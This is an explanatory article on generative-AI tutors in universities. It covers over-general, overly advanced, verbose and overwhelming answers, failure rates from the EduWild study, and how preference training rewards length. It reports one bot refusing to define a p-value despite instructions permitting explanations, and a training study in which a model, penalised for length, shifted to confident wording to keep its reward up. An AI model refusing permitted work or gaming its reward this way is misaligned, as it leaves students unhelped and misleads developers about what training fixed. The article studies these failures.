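# Generative-AI tutors in higher education: answers that are too general, too long or overwhelming

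## What is a generative-AI tutor, and how can a correct answer still fail a student?

A generative-AI tutor is a chatbot built on a large language model and set up to help students learn. A student types a question in ordinary language, and the tutor replies with an explanation, a hint, a question or feedback on the student's work. Computer tutors are decades old. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the earlier ones as adaptive problem sets with hints and feedback, and notes that the few that could hold a conversation, such as AutoTutor, were expensive to write. Language models removed much of that expense, since a lecturer can now set up a conversational tutor by describing in plain prose what it should do.

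Factual errors are the best-known weakness of these tools, but an accurate answer can still be too vague to use, or contain so much that the student misses the one sentence they needed. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 900 conversations that chatbots set up by higher-education teachers had with their intended users. They found some form of overload in more than three times as many conversations as incorrect content.

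### From language model to tutor

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numerical settings, often billions of them, until it predicts well which word or word fragment comes next. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies, so that it answers a question instead of merely extending it. To reply, the program assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, so two students who ask the same question can get different replies.

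A model's reply depends only on its training and the text it is continuing. What the student already knows, or what last week's lecture covered, makes no difference unless it appears in that text. Developers therefore turn a model into a tutor largely by adding to that text.

Most of the added text comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the student's first message. A lecturer might write that the tutor serves a first-year statistics course, should offer a hint before a solution and should keep replies under 150 words. Liu and colleagues studied bots from Playlab, a nonprofit platform where teachers write such instructions instead of code. The 35 bots that reached users had prompts with a median length of 500 words. A system prompt makes some continuations more probable than others, whereas a rule in conventional software runs the same way each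 time, so a model told to stay under 150 words can still produce a 400-word reply.

Tutors usually get course materials through retrieval. Software splits the lecture notes or textbook into passages, searches for those closest in meaning to the student's question, and adds them to the model's input before it replies. Tying answers to supplied material is called grounding. An early example was ShiffBot, which Google built with Daniel Shiffman, who teaches programming at New York University. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) reports that Shiffman's course used a programming tool with its own syntax, so the team had the bot retrieve relevant parts of the video lectures and refer students to them. Grounding can fail even when the material is there. Liu and colleagues give the example of a bot that has a marking rubric attached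 but grades an essay against generic criteria anyway. A retrieved passage also settles which definition the answer should follow, but not how much of it a given student can take in.

A student who opens a general chatbot gets a model similar to the tutor's, sometimes the same one, but without the lecturer's instructions or the course files, and it simply answers the question. Jurenka and colleagues point out that developers train general models to be "helpful", which can conflict with learning because a student can get homework answers directly and skip the practice the homework was for. The difference between a tutor and a general chatbot can be small, though. According to Vanacore and colleagues, many current tutors rely on the language model's default behaviour plus a well-written prompt, and only some use a model retrained for teaching. If the system prompt is short, the tutor mostly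 answers as the general chatbot would.

### Scaffolding and cognitive load

The usual starting point for judging whether a tutor's answer fits is scaffolding, meaning temporary help that lets a learner do what they could not yet do alone. The term goes back to Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976). Their paper, *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, studied how a tutor helped young children build a pyramid from wooden blocks, with the children doing most of the building. The University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists the six functions that came out of this work, among them cutting the number of steps to something the learner can manage, pointing out where an attempt differs from the ideal solution, and keeping frustration under control. The last function is demonstrating an idealised version of the task, so scaffolding has included demonstration from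 the start.

Vanacore and colleagues report that expert human tutors often begin with indirect cues, such as "what else?", which leave most of the thinking to the student. When the student is stuck, the same tutors take over the parts of the problem the student can't do, often with a worked example or an explanation. A tutor can err by giving the complete solution before the student has tried, when guided help was called for (an early full answer), or by continuing to hint or question when the student needs to be told (over-scaffolding).

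Cognitive load theory concerns how much new information a person can handle at once. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, review the theory, which they and others developed from the 1980s on. New information must pass through working memory, which can hold only a few items and only briefly, before it reaches long-term memory. Long-term memory has no known limit, and once something is stored there, working memory can treat it as a single item, however complicated it once was. A fluent reader of English takes in the word "characteristics" at a glance, while someone just learning the alphabet has to assemble it from unfamiliar letters. The same text can therefore be easy for one person and overwhelming for another, so a measure of difficulty is of little use if it ignores what the reader already knows.

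The theory distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the material, from extraneous load, which comes from its presentation. Intrinsic load depends on how many new elements the learner must hold in mind at once, and changes only if the task or the learner's knowledge changes. Presentation includes both the layout of an explanation and whatever the instruction requires the learner to do. *Cognitive load, affect, and regulatory strategies*, a 2026 restatement, treats the two loads as additive. A rambling explanation may therefore do little harm when the idea is easy but can overload a student when the idea is hard.

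Adding correct information can make learning harder. Sweller and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Chandler and Sweller on the flow of blood through the heart, lungs and body. A diagram showed the whole process, and some learners also received text describing it. Learners who had only the diagram did better. The explanation is that learners with both had to spend effort working out that the text and the diagram gave the same information. This is called the redundancy effect, and it contradicts the common assumption that presenting information a second time can do no harm.

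The evidence for the theory is partly indirect, because many of the experiments inferred load from what people learned instead of measuring it. The effects appear mainly with complex material, so the theory gives little reason to worry about an extra paragraph on an easy topic.

Prior knowledge can reverse the effect of help. *The expertise reversal effect* (2003), by Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, reviewed evidence that techniques that work very well for inexperienced learners can become ineffective, and sometimes harmful, for more experienced ones. "Expertise" here means knowledge of the particular task, as the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains, so a second-year student who has finished one statistics module can count as an expert on its contents. A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which Learning & the Brain's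 *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises for teachers, pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students with little prior knowledge learned more from high support, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.505), while students with a lot of prior knowledge learned more from low support, by a similar margin (d = 0.428). The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. *Self-explanation in the domain of statistics* (Leppink, 2012) also found it when comparing four methods of teaching statistics. However, prior knowledge is a continuum, and a lecturer cannot tell from these averages where on it a particular student sits.

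### Correct answers that do not fit

When students or staff complain that a tutor's answer is "too high-level", they may mean that it is too general, so that it is correct but too abstract or vague for the student to act on. Or they may mean nearly the opposite, that it is too advanced and assumes knowledge the student does not have. A general answer needs more substance, perhaps a concrete case or a missing step. An advanced answer needs simpler terms or an earlier starting point, and adding substance may make it worse. A university that logs both complaints under one label will have trouble fixing either problem.

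Verbosity is text beyond what a correct, clear and sufficient answer needs. A long answer is not necessarily verbose, because some proofs take a page. Cognitive overload occurs when a student gets more new information at once than they can process, given their level and the task. Unlike verbosity, overload depends on the reader, so three concise sentences containing six unknown terms can overload a beginner. In workshops that Jurenka and colleagues held in the UK, educators, mainly high-school teachers, complained of "wall-of-text" replies that were not adapted to a learner's level or cognitive load. Three adult learners taking an online programming course asked for short messages that led them in small steps.

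Question overload is a problem with replying to a message rather than reading it. Liu and colleagues use the term for cases where a bot asks several questions in one message and the student answers at most one, so the rest are lost. In their example, a student answers "yes" to a message with four sub-questions. Such a message may be quite short, so a word limit would not catch it.

### Five replies to "What is a p-value?"

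Suppose a first-year student, three weeks into an introductory statistics course, asks a tutor what a p-value is. The student is comfortable with percentages but has not yet studied hypothesis testing. Each of the following replies is correct.

The first reads: "A p-value is a number that helps researchers judge how strong the evidence in their data is." This is easy to understand but too general to be much use. The student cannot tell from it what the evidence is for or against, or whether 0.03 is stronger evidence than 0.3.

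Another student gets this answer: "It is the supremum, over parameter values in the null hypothesis, of the probability that the test statistic is at least as extreme as the value observed." This is more precise than most textbook definitions, but it is too advanced for the student, because "supremum", "parameter", "null hypothesis" and "test statistic" are all new terms, each defined partly through the others. For a final-year mathematics student, it may well be the best of the five answers, because it covers cases that simpler definitions skip.

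The third reply runs to 600 words. Its second paragraph gives a sound definition, but the reply goes on to cover the 0.05 threshold, two kinds of error, statistical power, one-sided and two-sided tests, confidence intervals and common misreadings, then ends with a summary that rewords the definition. The reply is verbose because the student asked for none of the later topics, and it causes cognitive overload because most of them are new to the student. The summary adds some of the redundancy that Chandler and Sweller found harmful to learning, since the student has to work out that it repeats the same definition. Unlike a statistician, a beginner has no way of knowing which paragraph answers the question.

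In the fourth case the tutor replies: "A p-value is a probability used in hypothesis tests. Have you met the null hypothesis yet? Which test are you running? What significance level does your course use? What does 'extreme' mean to you here? And what would you expect to see if there were no effect?" A human tutor might sensibly ask any one of these questions, but together they are question overload. The student can answer "no" to the first but can't answer the rest, and is likely to type "not sure" and make no progress. The reply is also a step towards over-scaffolding, because the student needed a definition. Liu and colleagues use the same student question to illustrate a more extreme failure, in which a bot whose instructions allow it to explain concepts refuses to define a p-value on the grounds that it cannot give answers.

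A reply that fits the student might read: "Suppose you flip a coin ten times to check whether it is fair, and nine flips come up the same way. With a fair coin, a result at least that lopsided happens only about 2% of the time. That 2% is the p-value, or how often you would see data at least this extreme if the coin were fair. It is not the chance that the coin is fair. If only six flips had come up the same way, would the p-value be larger or smaller?" This reply starts from percentages, which the student knows, introduces one new idea, heads off the most common misreading and ends with one question the student can answer. Like any short reply, it leaves out a lot, including the term "null hypothesis", which the student will need within a week or two.

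### Safety and reliability

For a tutor, safety concerns the harm students suffer when it does not behave as it should, rather than the dangerous instructions or loss of human control that the word often brings to mind in discussions of AI. Reliability is whether the tutor behaves as intended every time, for every student and throughout a conversation. A lecturer who tries the p-value question once and gets the coin example has learned only that the tutor can produce it. Five students asking the same question that evening might each get a different one of the five replies.

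Liu and colleagues tie reliability to how well a bot follows its instructions, but they note that following instructions closely does not make the instructions good. If a system prompt bans definitions and requires questions, a tutor could give the fourth reply every time. It would be reliable but still serve its students badly.

The most direct harm is confusion. According to *The Application of Cognitive Load Theory*, a 2025 article on designing health programmes, overloaded learners can feel confused and frustrated, and their motivation and engagement drop. Some then give up. Liu and colleagues include student abandonment among their failure types, and their example is a conversation in which the bot asks a guiding question and the student sends no further messages. A log cannot show whether that student gave up or had got the help they wanted, so abandonment is weaker evidence of harm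 than it looks.

False confidence is harder to notice because the student is satisfied. Jurenka and colleagues warn that getting expert-looking answers on demand can make students think they have mastered a topic before they have. A student who accepts the vague first reply may go into an exam believing they know the topic.

These harms may also affect some students more than others. *Working memory in technology-enhanced language learning* (Deng, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of interactive language-learning tools from before the spread of AI. It found that the tools frequently caused overload and that unequal results were linked to differences in students' working-memory capacity. The review found only four comparable studies of AI tools, and these largely lacked direct measures of working memory, so it is unclear whether AI tutors narrow or widen that gap. Replies like the 600-word one could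 widen it, because students who most need help have to read everything, while those who already half-know the answer can find it in seconds.

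## How often do these failures occur in real courses?

The most detailed count comes from EduWild, the collection of chatbot conversations that Liu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University assembled from Playlab. Earlier collections mostly contain synthetic dialogues, simulated students or conversations with one general-purpose chatbot. EduWild contains students' conversations with bots that lecturers built for their own courses. It also includes each bot's system prompt, so a rater can check a reply against the lecturer's instructions.

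The bots came from a nine-week online training programme on AI for higher-education teachers, which ran repeatedly between February 2025 and July 2026. Participants had to build at least one chatbot and could choose whether to share it. The dataset has 1,726 conversations with 217 bots, but in nearly half of the conversations teachers were trying out their own bots or a colleague's. The analysis excludes those and covers the 900 conversations that intended users had with 35 bots, built by only 15 teachers.

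Most of the 35 bots served students, but only eight were mainly for teaching. Another 13 mainly provided information, such as answers about a syllabus, and 14 helped with tasks such as writing. The failure rates therefore describe course chatbots in general and might differ at a university that runs only subject tutors.

### What counted as a failure

Liu and colleagues drew up 29 failure codes, most of them from earlier research on tutoring, and sorted them into four groups. Seven factual codes cover wrong, incomplete or inconsistent content and breaches of the lecturer's restrictions. Nine workflow codes cover breakdowns in the conversation, such as unanswered questions, repetition or a missing step. Six diagnostic codes apply when a bot misreads the student's level, mistakes or request. Seven pedagogical codes cover teaching choices, such as how much to explain at once and when to give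 the answer.

The researchers compared a language model's labels with their own on 45 conversations, then used the model to apply the codes. A conversation can receive several codes, but each code counts only once per conversation, however often the failure recurs.

| Failure | When a conversation received the code | Share of the 900 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped workflow step | The bot left out a step that the system prompt required, such as an opening check-in | 53.8% |
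| Cognitive overload | The bot delivered too much content at once for the student's level or the task | 27.1% |
| Question overload | The bot asked several questions in one message and the student answered at most one | 21.1% |
| Incorrect content | The bot gave false, invented or miscalculated information, or misgraded an answer | 10.1% |
| Misjudged level | The explanation was too hard or too easy for the level the student had shown | 10% or less |
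| Incomplete or imprecise content | Nothing was wrong, but the reply omitted a required element or was too vague for the goal in the system prompt | 10% or less |
| Ignored learner signal | The student voiced confusion, frustration or lack of time, and the bot carried on unchanged | 10% or less |

In the codebook's example of misjudged level, a student who has never seen a fraction gets an explanation of division based on limits. Its example of imprecise content is an explanation of photosynthesis that leaves out light, although the system prompt lists light as a target concept. In its example of an ignored signal, a student writes "I still don't get it" and the bot repeats its explanation word for word.

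None of these codes exactly matches the complaint "too general" or "too advanced". "Misjudged level" covers answers that are too easy as well as those that are too advanced. "Imprecise content" covers a general answer only if it is too vague for the lecturer's stated goal, whether or not the student could use it.

The low rates for these codes are also hard to interpret because students wrote so little. The median conversation contained three student messages, and the median student message was nine words long. If a confused student types only "ok", raters have little basis for judging whether the tutor misjudged the student's level or ignored a sign of confusion. Cognitive overload is easier to detect, since a rater can compare the amount of content with the task even when the student has written almost nothing. EduWild therefore provides good evidence that overload is common, but much weaker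 evidence that badly pitched answers are rare.

The 53.8% figure for skipped steps may instead be too high. In 28% of the conversations, the student left after a single exchange, so the bot had no chance to give any required closing summary. Some of these conversations may have been counted as skipped steps even though the bot would have followed its instructions.

### Two kinds of overload

Cognitive overload, question overload or both occurred in 334 conversations (37.1% of the total). Of these, 144 had only cognitive overload, 90 had only question overload, and 100 had both (11.1% of the total).

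The two failures occur together in twice as many conversations as the roughly 51 that chance would predict. A bot that writes too much may also tend to ask too much, or longer conversations may give both failures more chances to occur.

Cognitive overload comes from reading a message and question overload from replying to it, so the two overlap only partly. A long explanation, for example, may contain no questions. Liu and colleagues therefore argue for addressing the amount of information and the number of questions separately.

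The median chatbot message was 141 words long, about 16 times the length of the median student message. Most students can read 141 words in under a minute, so length alone did not make the typical message overwhelming.

But a bot can rarely work out from nine words what the student already knows or where they are stuck. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) also reports that students often sent short or underspecified prompts, in this case to a tutor for an introductory programming course. Some sent only code and expected the tutor to work out what they wanted. A bot can respond to such a message by asking several questions or covering several possibilities, and either reply may overload the student.

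### How far the EduWild rates carry over

All the conversations come from one platform, and the bots were built by teachers who had joined a course on AI and then chose to share their work. The five busiest bots accounted for 56.4% of the conversations, while half of the 35 bots had fewer than ten each, so one badly designed bot can shift an overall rate. For example, a physics tutor gave the full answer early in about 54% of its 113 conversations, compared with 8.6% of all conversations.

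The underlying model matters too. When the researchers exported the data, 30 of the 35 bots were set to use Anthropic's Claude and five to use OpenAI's GPT. Conversations from early 2025 probably came from older models than the ones on record.

Whether a reply is "too much" is also a matter of judgement, and a model made nearly all of these judgements. The researchers list cognitive overload among the codes that depend on how the judge sees the task's demands and the learner's needs, and they call for more human review. A stricter or more lenient judge could have given a figure other than 27.1% for the same bots.

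A later experiment by the same team gives some idea of how much the rates can vary. Paid college students in the United States acted as the intended users of the ten busiest bots, and the same judge labelled the conversations. With the bots unchanged, cognitive overload appeared in 39.7% of conversations and question overload in 27.7%. Each bot counted equally in these figures, and participants had to chat for at least three minutes, which left more time for problems to appear. For similar bots with no special precautions, a lecturer might reasonably expect cognitive overload in between a quarter and two-fifths of conversations.

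### What students elsewhere complained about

Reports on other university tutors mostly count complaints, not failures found in logs. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) reports the heaviest use, by 309 students in a spring 2025 cybersecurity course at Arizona State University. They sent 142,526 messages to a tutor that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and was instructed to guide them with questions instead of giving answers.

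By the end of the semester, 168 of the 293 students surveyed (57.3%) had stopped using the tutor or cut back. The most common reason, given by 77 students, was that it was bad at harder challenges. Another 28 complained of repetitive replies, 20 of wrong or misleading replies and nine of vague replies. One student gave up when the tutor "just repeated steps that I found confusing", which is close to EduWild's ignored learner signal.

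Most of the students (64.8%) nevertheless found the replies easy to understand. But a reply can be easy to understand and still not help with the next step. Tompkins and colleagues report generic advice especially in modules where a failed attempt produced an uninformative error message. Some of the complaints categorized as "bad at harder challenges" may therefore be about answers that were too general, though the survey does not separate the two.

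*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of courses. The researchers asked students what they disliked about the AI aids their lecturers had designed and how to improve them. Of the 1,157 informative answers, 20.1% included a request for a closer fit with the course, 19.9% for clearer or deeper explanations, and only 10.5% for better accuracy.

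However, the theme of clearer or deeper explanations combines opposite requests. Some students wanted concise answers, while one wanted "more in-depth responses that explain what I may be doing wrong". The 19.9% therefore does not show whether replies were more often too long or not detailed enough. It does fit the pattern at Arizona State, where repetition put off more students than errors did.

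### Why the rates differ between studies

Some of the difference comes from the questions researchers ask. *WIP* (2025), a work-in-progress paper on a tutor for undergraduate circuit analysis, reports that 90.9% of 66 student responses called its homework feedback helpful and only one reported errors. The researchers asked only whether students found the feedback useful, and a student can say yes after skipping half of it. About 6% of the responses said the feedback told students what they already knew, a mismatch with their level that a yes-or-no question would not normally reveal.

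Survey wording can also make students' ratings more favourable. In *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering*, O'Regan and Kokaram (2026) surveyed a master's class at Trinity College Dublin whose tutor ran on GPT-4o-mini and drew on the lecture materials. About 86% of the 36 students agreed that its answers were helpful and informative. In response to an open question, the same students raised four concerns about answer quality, ranging from vague replies to incorrect ones. O'Regan and Kokaram warn that their positively worded statements probably inflated agreement. Students also earned 1% of their course grade for completing the survey.

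Complaints may also depend on when students use a tutor. The Dublin class sent 1,889 queries in seven weeks, about 44 per student, and 38.3% of them arrived on the day of one exam in which the tutor was allowed. O'Regan and Kokaram found similar peaks before exams in reports on other tutors, although total use varied from 3.5 queries per student to almost 52. A student in an exam has little patience for a long reply or a string of questions, so the same tutor could draw more complaints that day than in an ordinary week.

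Prompts and settings also determine which failures are possible. The course assistant HiTA, which ran on GPT-4, had served about 2,000 students at three institutions by spring 2024. In *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), human annotators read 200 HiTA conversations from each of six courses and judged most replies correct and helpful. Few replies included a dedicated example, which general answers tend to lack. The assistant asked a follow-up question in only about 11% of the conversations, and students in advanced courses often ignored these questions. Even with the same rater and definition, follow-up questions could therefore have overloaded students in at most about 11% of HiTA conversations, roughly half the EduWild rate.

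A smaller model can have the opposite problem and give too little detail. In *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning*, Caccavale, Gargalo and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot at the Technical University of Denmark that played the staff of a pharmaceutical company while students audited the company. They chose a small model, FLAN-T5, to limit invented answers, and it replied from a store of teachers' past answers. Students complained of answers that were repetitive, unrelated to the question or lacking in detail. Yet some had chosen the chatbot over a teacher because they expected it to elaborate less. A reply that one student calls concise may be too thin for another, so counts of "bad answers" depend on which students are asked as well as on the tutor.

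The percentages also depend on which students are counted. The 19.9% who asked for clearer or deeper explanations in the 19-university trial are about 230 students, which is 11% of everyone who returned the survey and under 5% of the 4,898 students in the classes. Most students did not respond, and it is not known how many of them had the same complaint.

EduWild's rates count conversations, and a student may have many in a term. If each conversation independently carried a 27.1% chance of cognitive overload, a student would have about a 60% chance of experiencing it at least once in three conversations and about a 96% chance in ten. Real conversations are not independent, because some students and bots are much more prone to overload than others. Still, the share of students affected over a term is likely to be well above the share of conversations.

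## Why do language models write answers that are too long?

The chatbot replies in EduWild were typically many times longer than the student messages they answered. This is partly because of how developers train models. Once a model can continue text fluently, they reward answers that win comparisons with other answers, and longer answers may win more often. They also usually reward each answer on its own, although a tutor could save some of its explanation for the next message.

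### How preference training can reward length

In preference training, a person, or sometimes another language model, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices. It reads a question and an answer and outputs a score, and developers adjust it until preferred answers generally score higher than rejected ones. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read the new answers, so developers can easily repeat this last step many thousands of times.

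The reward model is trained on which answers raters preferred, but not on their reasons. Suppose raters prefer the longer answer in 60% of comparisons because it more often includes a step that the shorter one leaves out. Length is much easier to detect than a missing step, so the reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself. The language model can then raise its score by adding words, whether or not they help the reader.

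*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Shen and colleagues that found this shortcut in reward models. It also cites Hu and colleagues, who argue that longer answers are preferred mainly because they contain more information. That is only partly reassuring for a tutor, since extra correct information can still overload a beginner.

Training can also turn a mild preference into a strong habit. In the usual formula, the chance that one answer beats another depends on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance of winning. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for where training ends up if it runs to completion:

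new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

Here β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a 100-word and a 300-word answer were equally likely before training, and the longer one scores 0.5 higher. With β = 0.25, training makes the longer answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the shorter one, so the model gives it about 88% of the time, although raters preferred the longer answer in only 62% of comparisons. Real training doesn't fully reach this ideal result, but a small β pushes the model in the same direction.

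### How strong the bias still is

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models on school mathematics problems, where a correct solution stays correct when padded. For each problem they generated a wrong solution, a correct solution of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct solution (477 words). An unbiased reward model should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct solution is padded.

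| Reward model | Correct solution won when short | Correct solution won when padded | Link between length and score on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, did no better than chance unless the correct solution was also the longer one. The four newer models did 7.5 to 25 percentage points worse when the correct solution was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can go too far, so that a short wrong answer scores higher than a long correct one.

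The last column, which gives the rank correlation between length and score, seems to contradict this. The correlation is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the score always rises with length. On a general benchmark, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores. One possible explanation is that longer answers there are often more complete, while the padding in the mathematics test added little to a solution that already worked. If so, the correlation reflects both bias and deserved credit.

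*PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also found a mild link between an answer's length and its reward-model score. To build a training dataset, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o write several answers to each expert-level question and kept the one that the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B scored highest. In a check of 5,000 questions with five answers each, the longest answer scored highest 30.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, close to the 0.27 that Fein and colleagues measured for the same reward model.

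However, both figures pool answers to different questions. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same question, the strength of the link averaged only about 0.10 across the five reward models. This figure is more relevant to training, which compares answers to the same question, and it suggests that length now has a fairly small effect in models of this kind. It is unclear whether the same holds for Claude, GPT or Gemini, because their developers keep their reward models private.

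Even when the reward model has only a weak length bias, a model can learn to write long answers from the examples it imitates. The answers in PiKa average about 5,300 characters, or roughly 800 words, and Yin and colleagues present this as a strength because long answers contain more detail. PiKa's questions ask for in-depth analysis, so the length may be appropriate. But a model trained on such examples may write in the same style even when a first-year student asks for a definition.

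### What happens when developers penalise length

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tried this on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or word fragments) and repeated each training run four times.

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its score on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same as before training, so the penalty caused both changes.

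Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The training still pushes the model towards higher scores, so when longer answers stop scoring higher, the model shifts to other features that do, probably including confident wording. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced, by an average of 22.6 percentage points, how often it beat a wrong one.

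Developers can easily miss the substitution. They often test a correction by rescoring a fixed collection of answers, but after training the model writes different answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on the fixed collection alone can distinguish a real fix from a bias that has moved elsewhere. They also reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported the evidence needed to tell the two apart. They recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery together in the trained model's own answers.

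The experiment used one small model, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how common it is in commercial models. Still, it gives universities a reason to check accuracy and confidence when a new model version suddenly gives shorter answers, because a short answer that is confidently wrong is harder for students to deal with than a long one they can skim.

### Training on one reply at a time

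Training can produce long answers in ways other than length bias. Lamparth and colleagues describe preference training in its common simplified form, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one answer and gets one score. The score doesn't reflect what the student would have written next.

Under that arrangement, a model gains nothing by leaving material for later. A rater who sees a single reply to "What is a p-value?" may reasonably prefer the one that also covers the 0.05 threshold and the two kinds of error, since there will be no second message to cover them. The 600-word reply would make a decent handout, but it is too long for a conversation. A human tutor can give the definition, see whether the student follows, and add the threshold later or not at all.

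Google had a similar problem when it developed its LearnLM tutor in 2024. Jurenka and colleagues first tried to make the model behave like a tutor through written instructions alone. Simple requests worked, such as matching vocabulary to a learner's school year, but the results were inconsistent. They concluded that instructions can only partly change the behaviour a model learned in earlier training.

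They therefore trained Google's Gemini 1.0 further on example tutoring conversations, some largely written by teachers and others by language models. They considered long conversations crucial because these show how a tutor should adjust as the conversation goes on. The teacher-written examples were especially useful for style, including when to pause. In Google's tests, educators preferred the resulting tutor to Gemini 1.0 with a tutoring prompt on most measures of teaching quality.

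That comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The advantage over a prompted general model was already much smaller with Gemini 1.0 than with its predecessor, PaLM 2, and current models follow instructions far better than either. Jurenka and colleagues also trained only on examples and planned to add preference training later, so their results do not show what would happen if developers rewarded whole conversations instead of single replies.

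### Writing more when uncertain

Models also tend to write more when they are uncertain, a pattern known as verbosity compensation. A model is uncertain in this sense when it spreads its probability over many possible continuations instead of concentrating it on a few. Borisov and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that models often used more words than necessary even when asked to be concise. GPT-4 did so about half the time on some tasks. The wordy answers were often less accurate than the concise ones and tended to show statistical signs of uncertainty.

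For students, a long answer from a chatbot may be a sign that the model has no clear best answer, whereas a long answer in a textbook usually reflects an author who knows a lot. The link between length and uncertainty is only a tendency, and question difficulty may partly explain it, since hard questions require longer answers and also produce more errors.

Extra text can also introduce errors. Borisov and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chiang and Lee that gave models questions that already contained the answer. Models that had gone through preference training still wrote out long calculations, which often led them to wrong answers. So it makes sense for staff to look for mistakes in a tutor's longest replies, although short ones may be wrong too.

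### How much surplus text models write

YapBench, which Borisov and colleagues released in January 2026, measures surplus text directly. It contains 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough. Sixty are empty or unclear, such as "help" or "it doesn't work", and call for a brief request to clarify. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or a single command. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient. The score for a model's answer is:

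YapScore = max(0, response length − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

YapScore measures length in characters. For example, one prompt asks for the freezing point of water in Celsius, and the baseline, the shortest sufficient answer, is "0", which has one character. A correct reply that adds the Fahrenheit value and a note about pressure and impurities has 147 characters, so its YapScore is 147 − 1 = 146. Answers shorter than the baseline score 0. The benchmark does not check correctness, so the wrong answer "5" would also score 0.

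Borisov and colleagues ran 76 models with no system prompt. They took each model's median score in the three categories and averaged the three medians. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Unclear prompts | Single facts | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
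| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

The most verbose model wrote about 63 times as much surplus text as the least verbose. The median model added about 270 characters (some 45 words) to answers that needed almost none. The least verbose was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, so more capable models are not automatically more concise. Surplus text rose slightly with release date, but the correlation was weak (0.21 across 57 models). Developers have since replaced many of these models, so a university would need fresh figures for the one it uses.

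The column for unclear prompts matters most for tutoring, because students' messages are often as vague. GPT-5 wrote almost no extra text when asked for a simple fact, but a median of 272.5 extra characters when the message was unclear. Borisov and colleagues interpret this as a habit of giving generic help instead of asking what the person wants. For instance, when the whole message was "42", Gemini 3 Flash replied with facts about chemistry, baseball and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

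### Why a tutoring question has no single shortest answer

YapBench works because its prompts have one obvious short answer. Borisov and colleagues removed or rewrote prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about what counted as a sufficient answer. Most tutoring questions would not pass this review, because what is sufficient depends on what the student knows and what the lecturer wants them to practise.

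The p-value replies show the difficulty. The definition that uses "supremum" has 154 characters, and the coin example has 413. If the reference answer is the definition, which suits a final-year mathematics student, the coin example has a YapScore of 259. If the reference is the coin example, which suits the first-year student, both score 0, even though this student cannot understand the definition. The vague reply about judging "how strong the evidence in their data is" has 92 characters and scores 0 in both cases.

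A university that chose its tutor by YapScore alone could therefore end up with replies that are too general or too advanced. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts for which detail is useful, including teaching, so that the benchmark does not reward excessive brevity. Until then, the score is better suited to comparing how models handle simple requests, such as a question about a deadline or a command, than to judging explanations.

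### How human tutors' messages compare

*Comparing Behavioral Patterns of LLM and Human Tutors* (Kucheria, Sawhney and Hellas, 2025) evaluated language models' tutoring messages against what people wrote in the same situation. It used CIMA, a collection of text dialogues in which 77 English speakers practised Italian prepositional phrases and three human tutors responded to each student message. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B the same conversations and grammar rules and had them write the tutor's next message.

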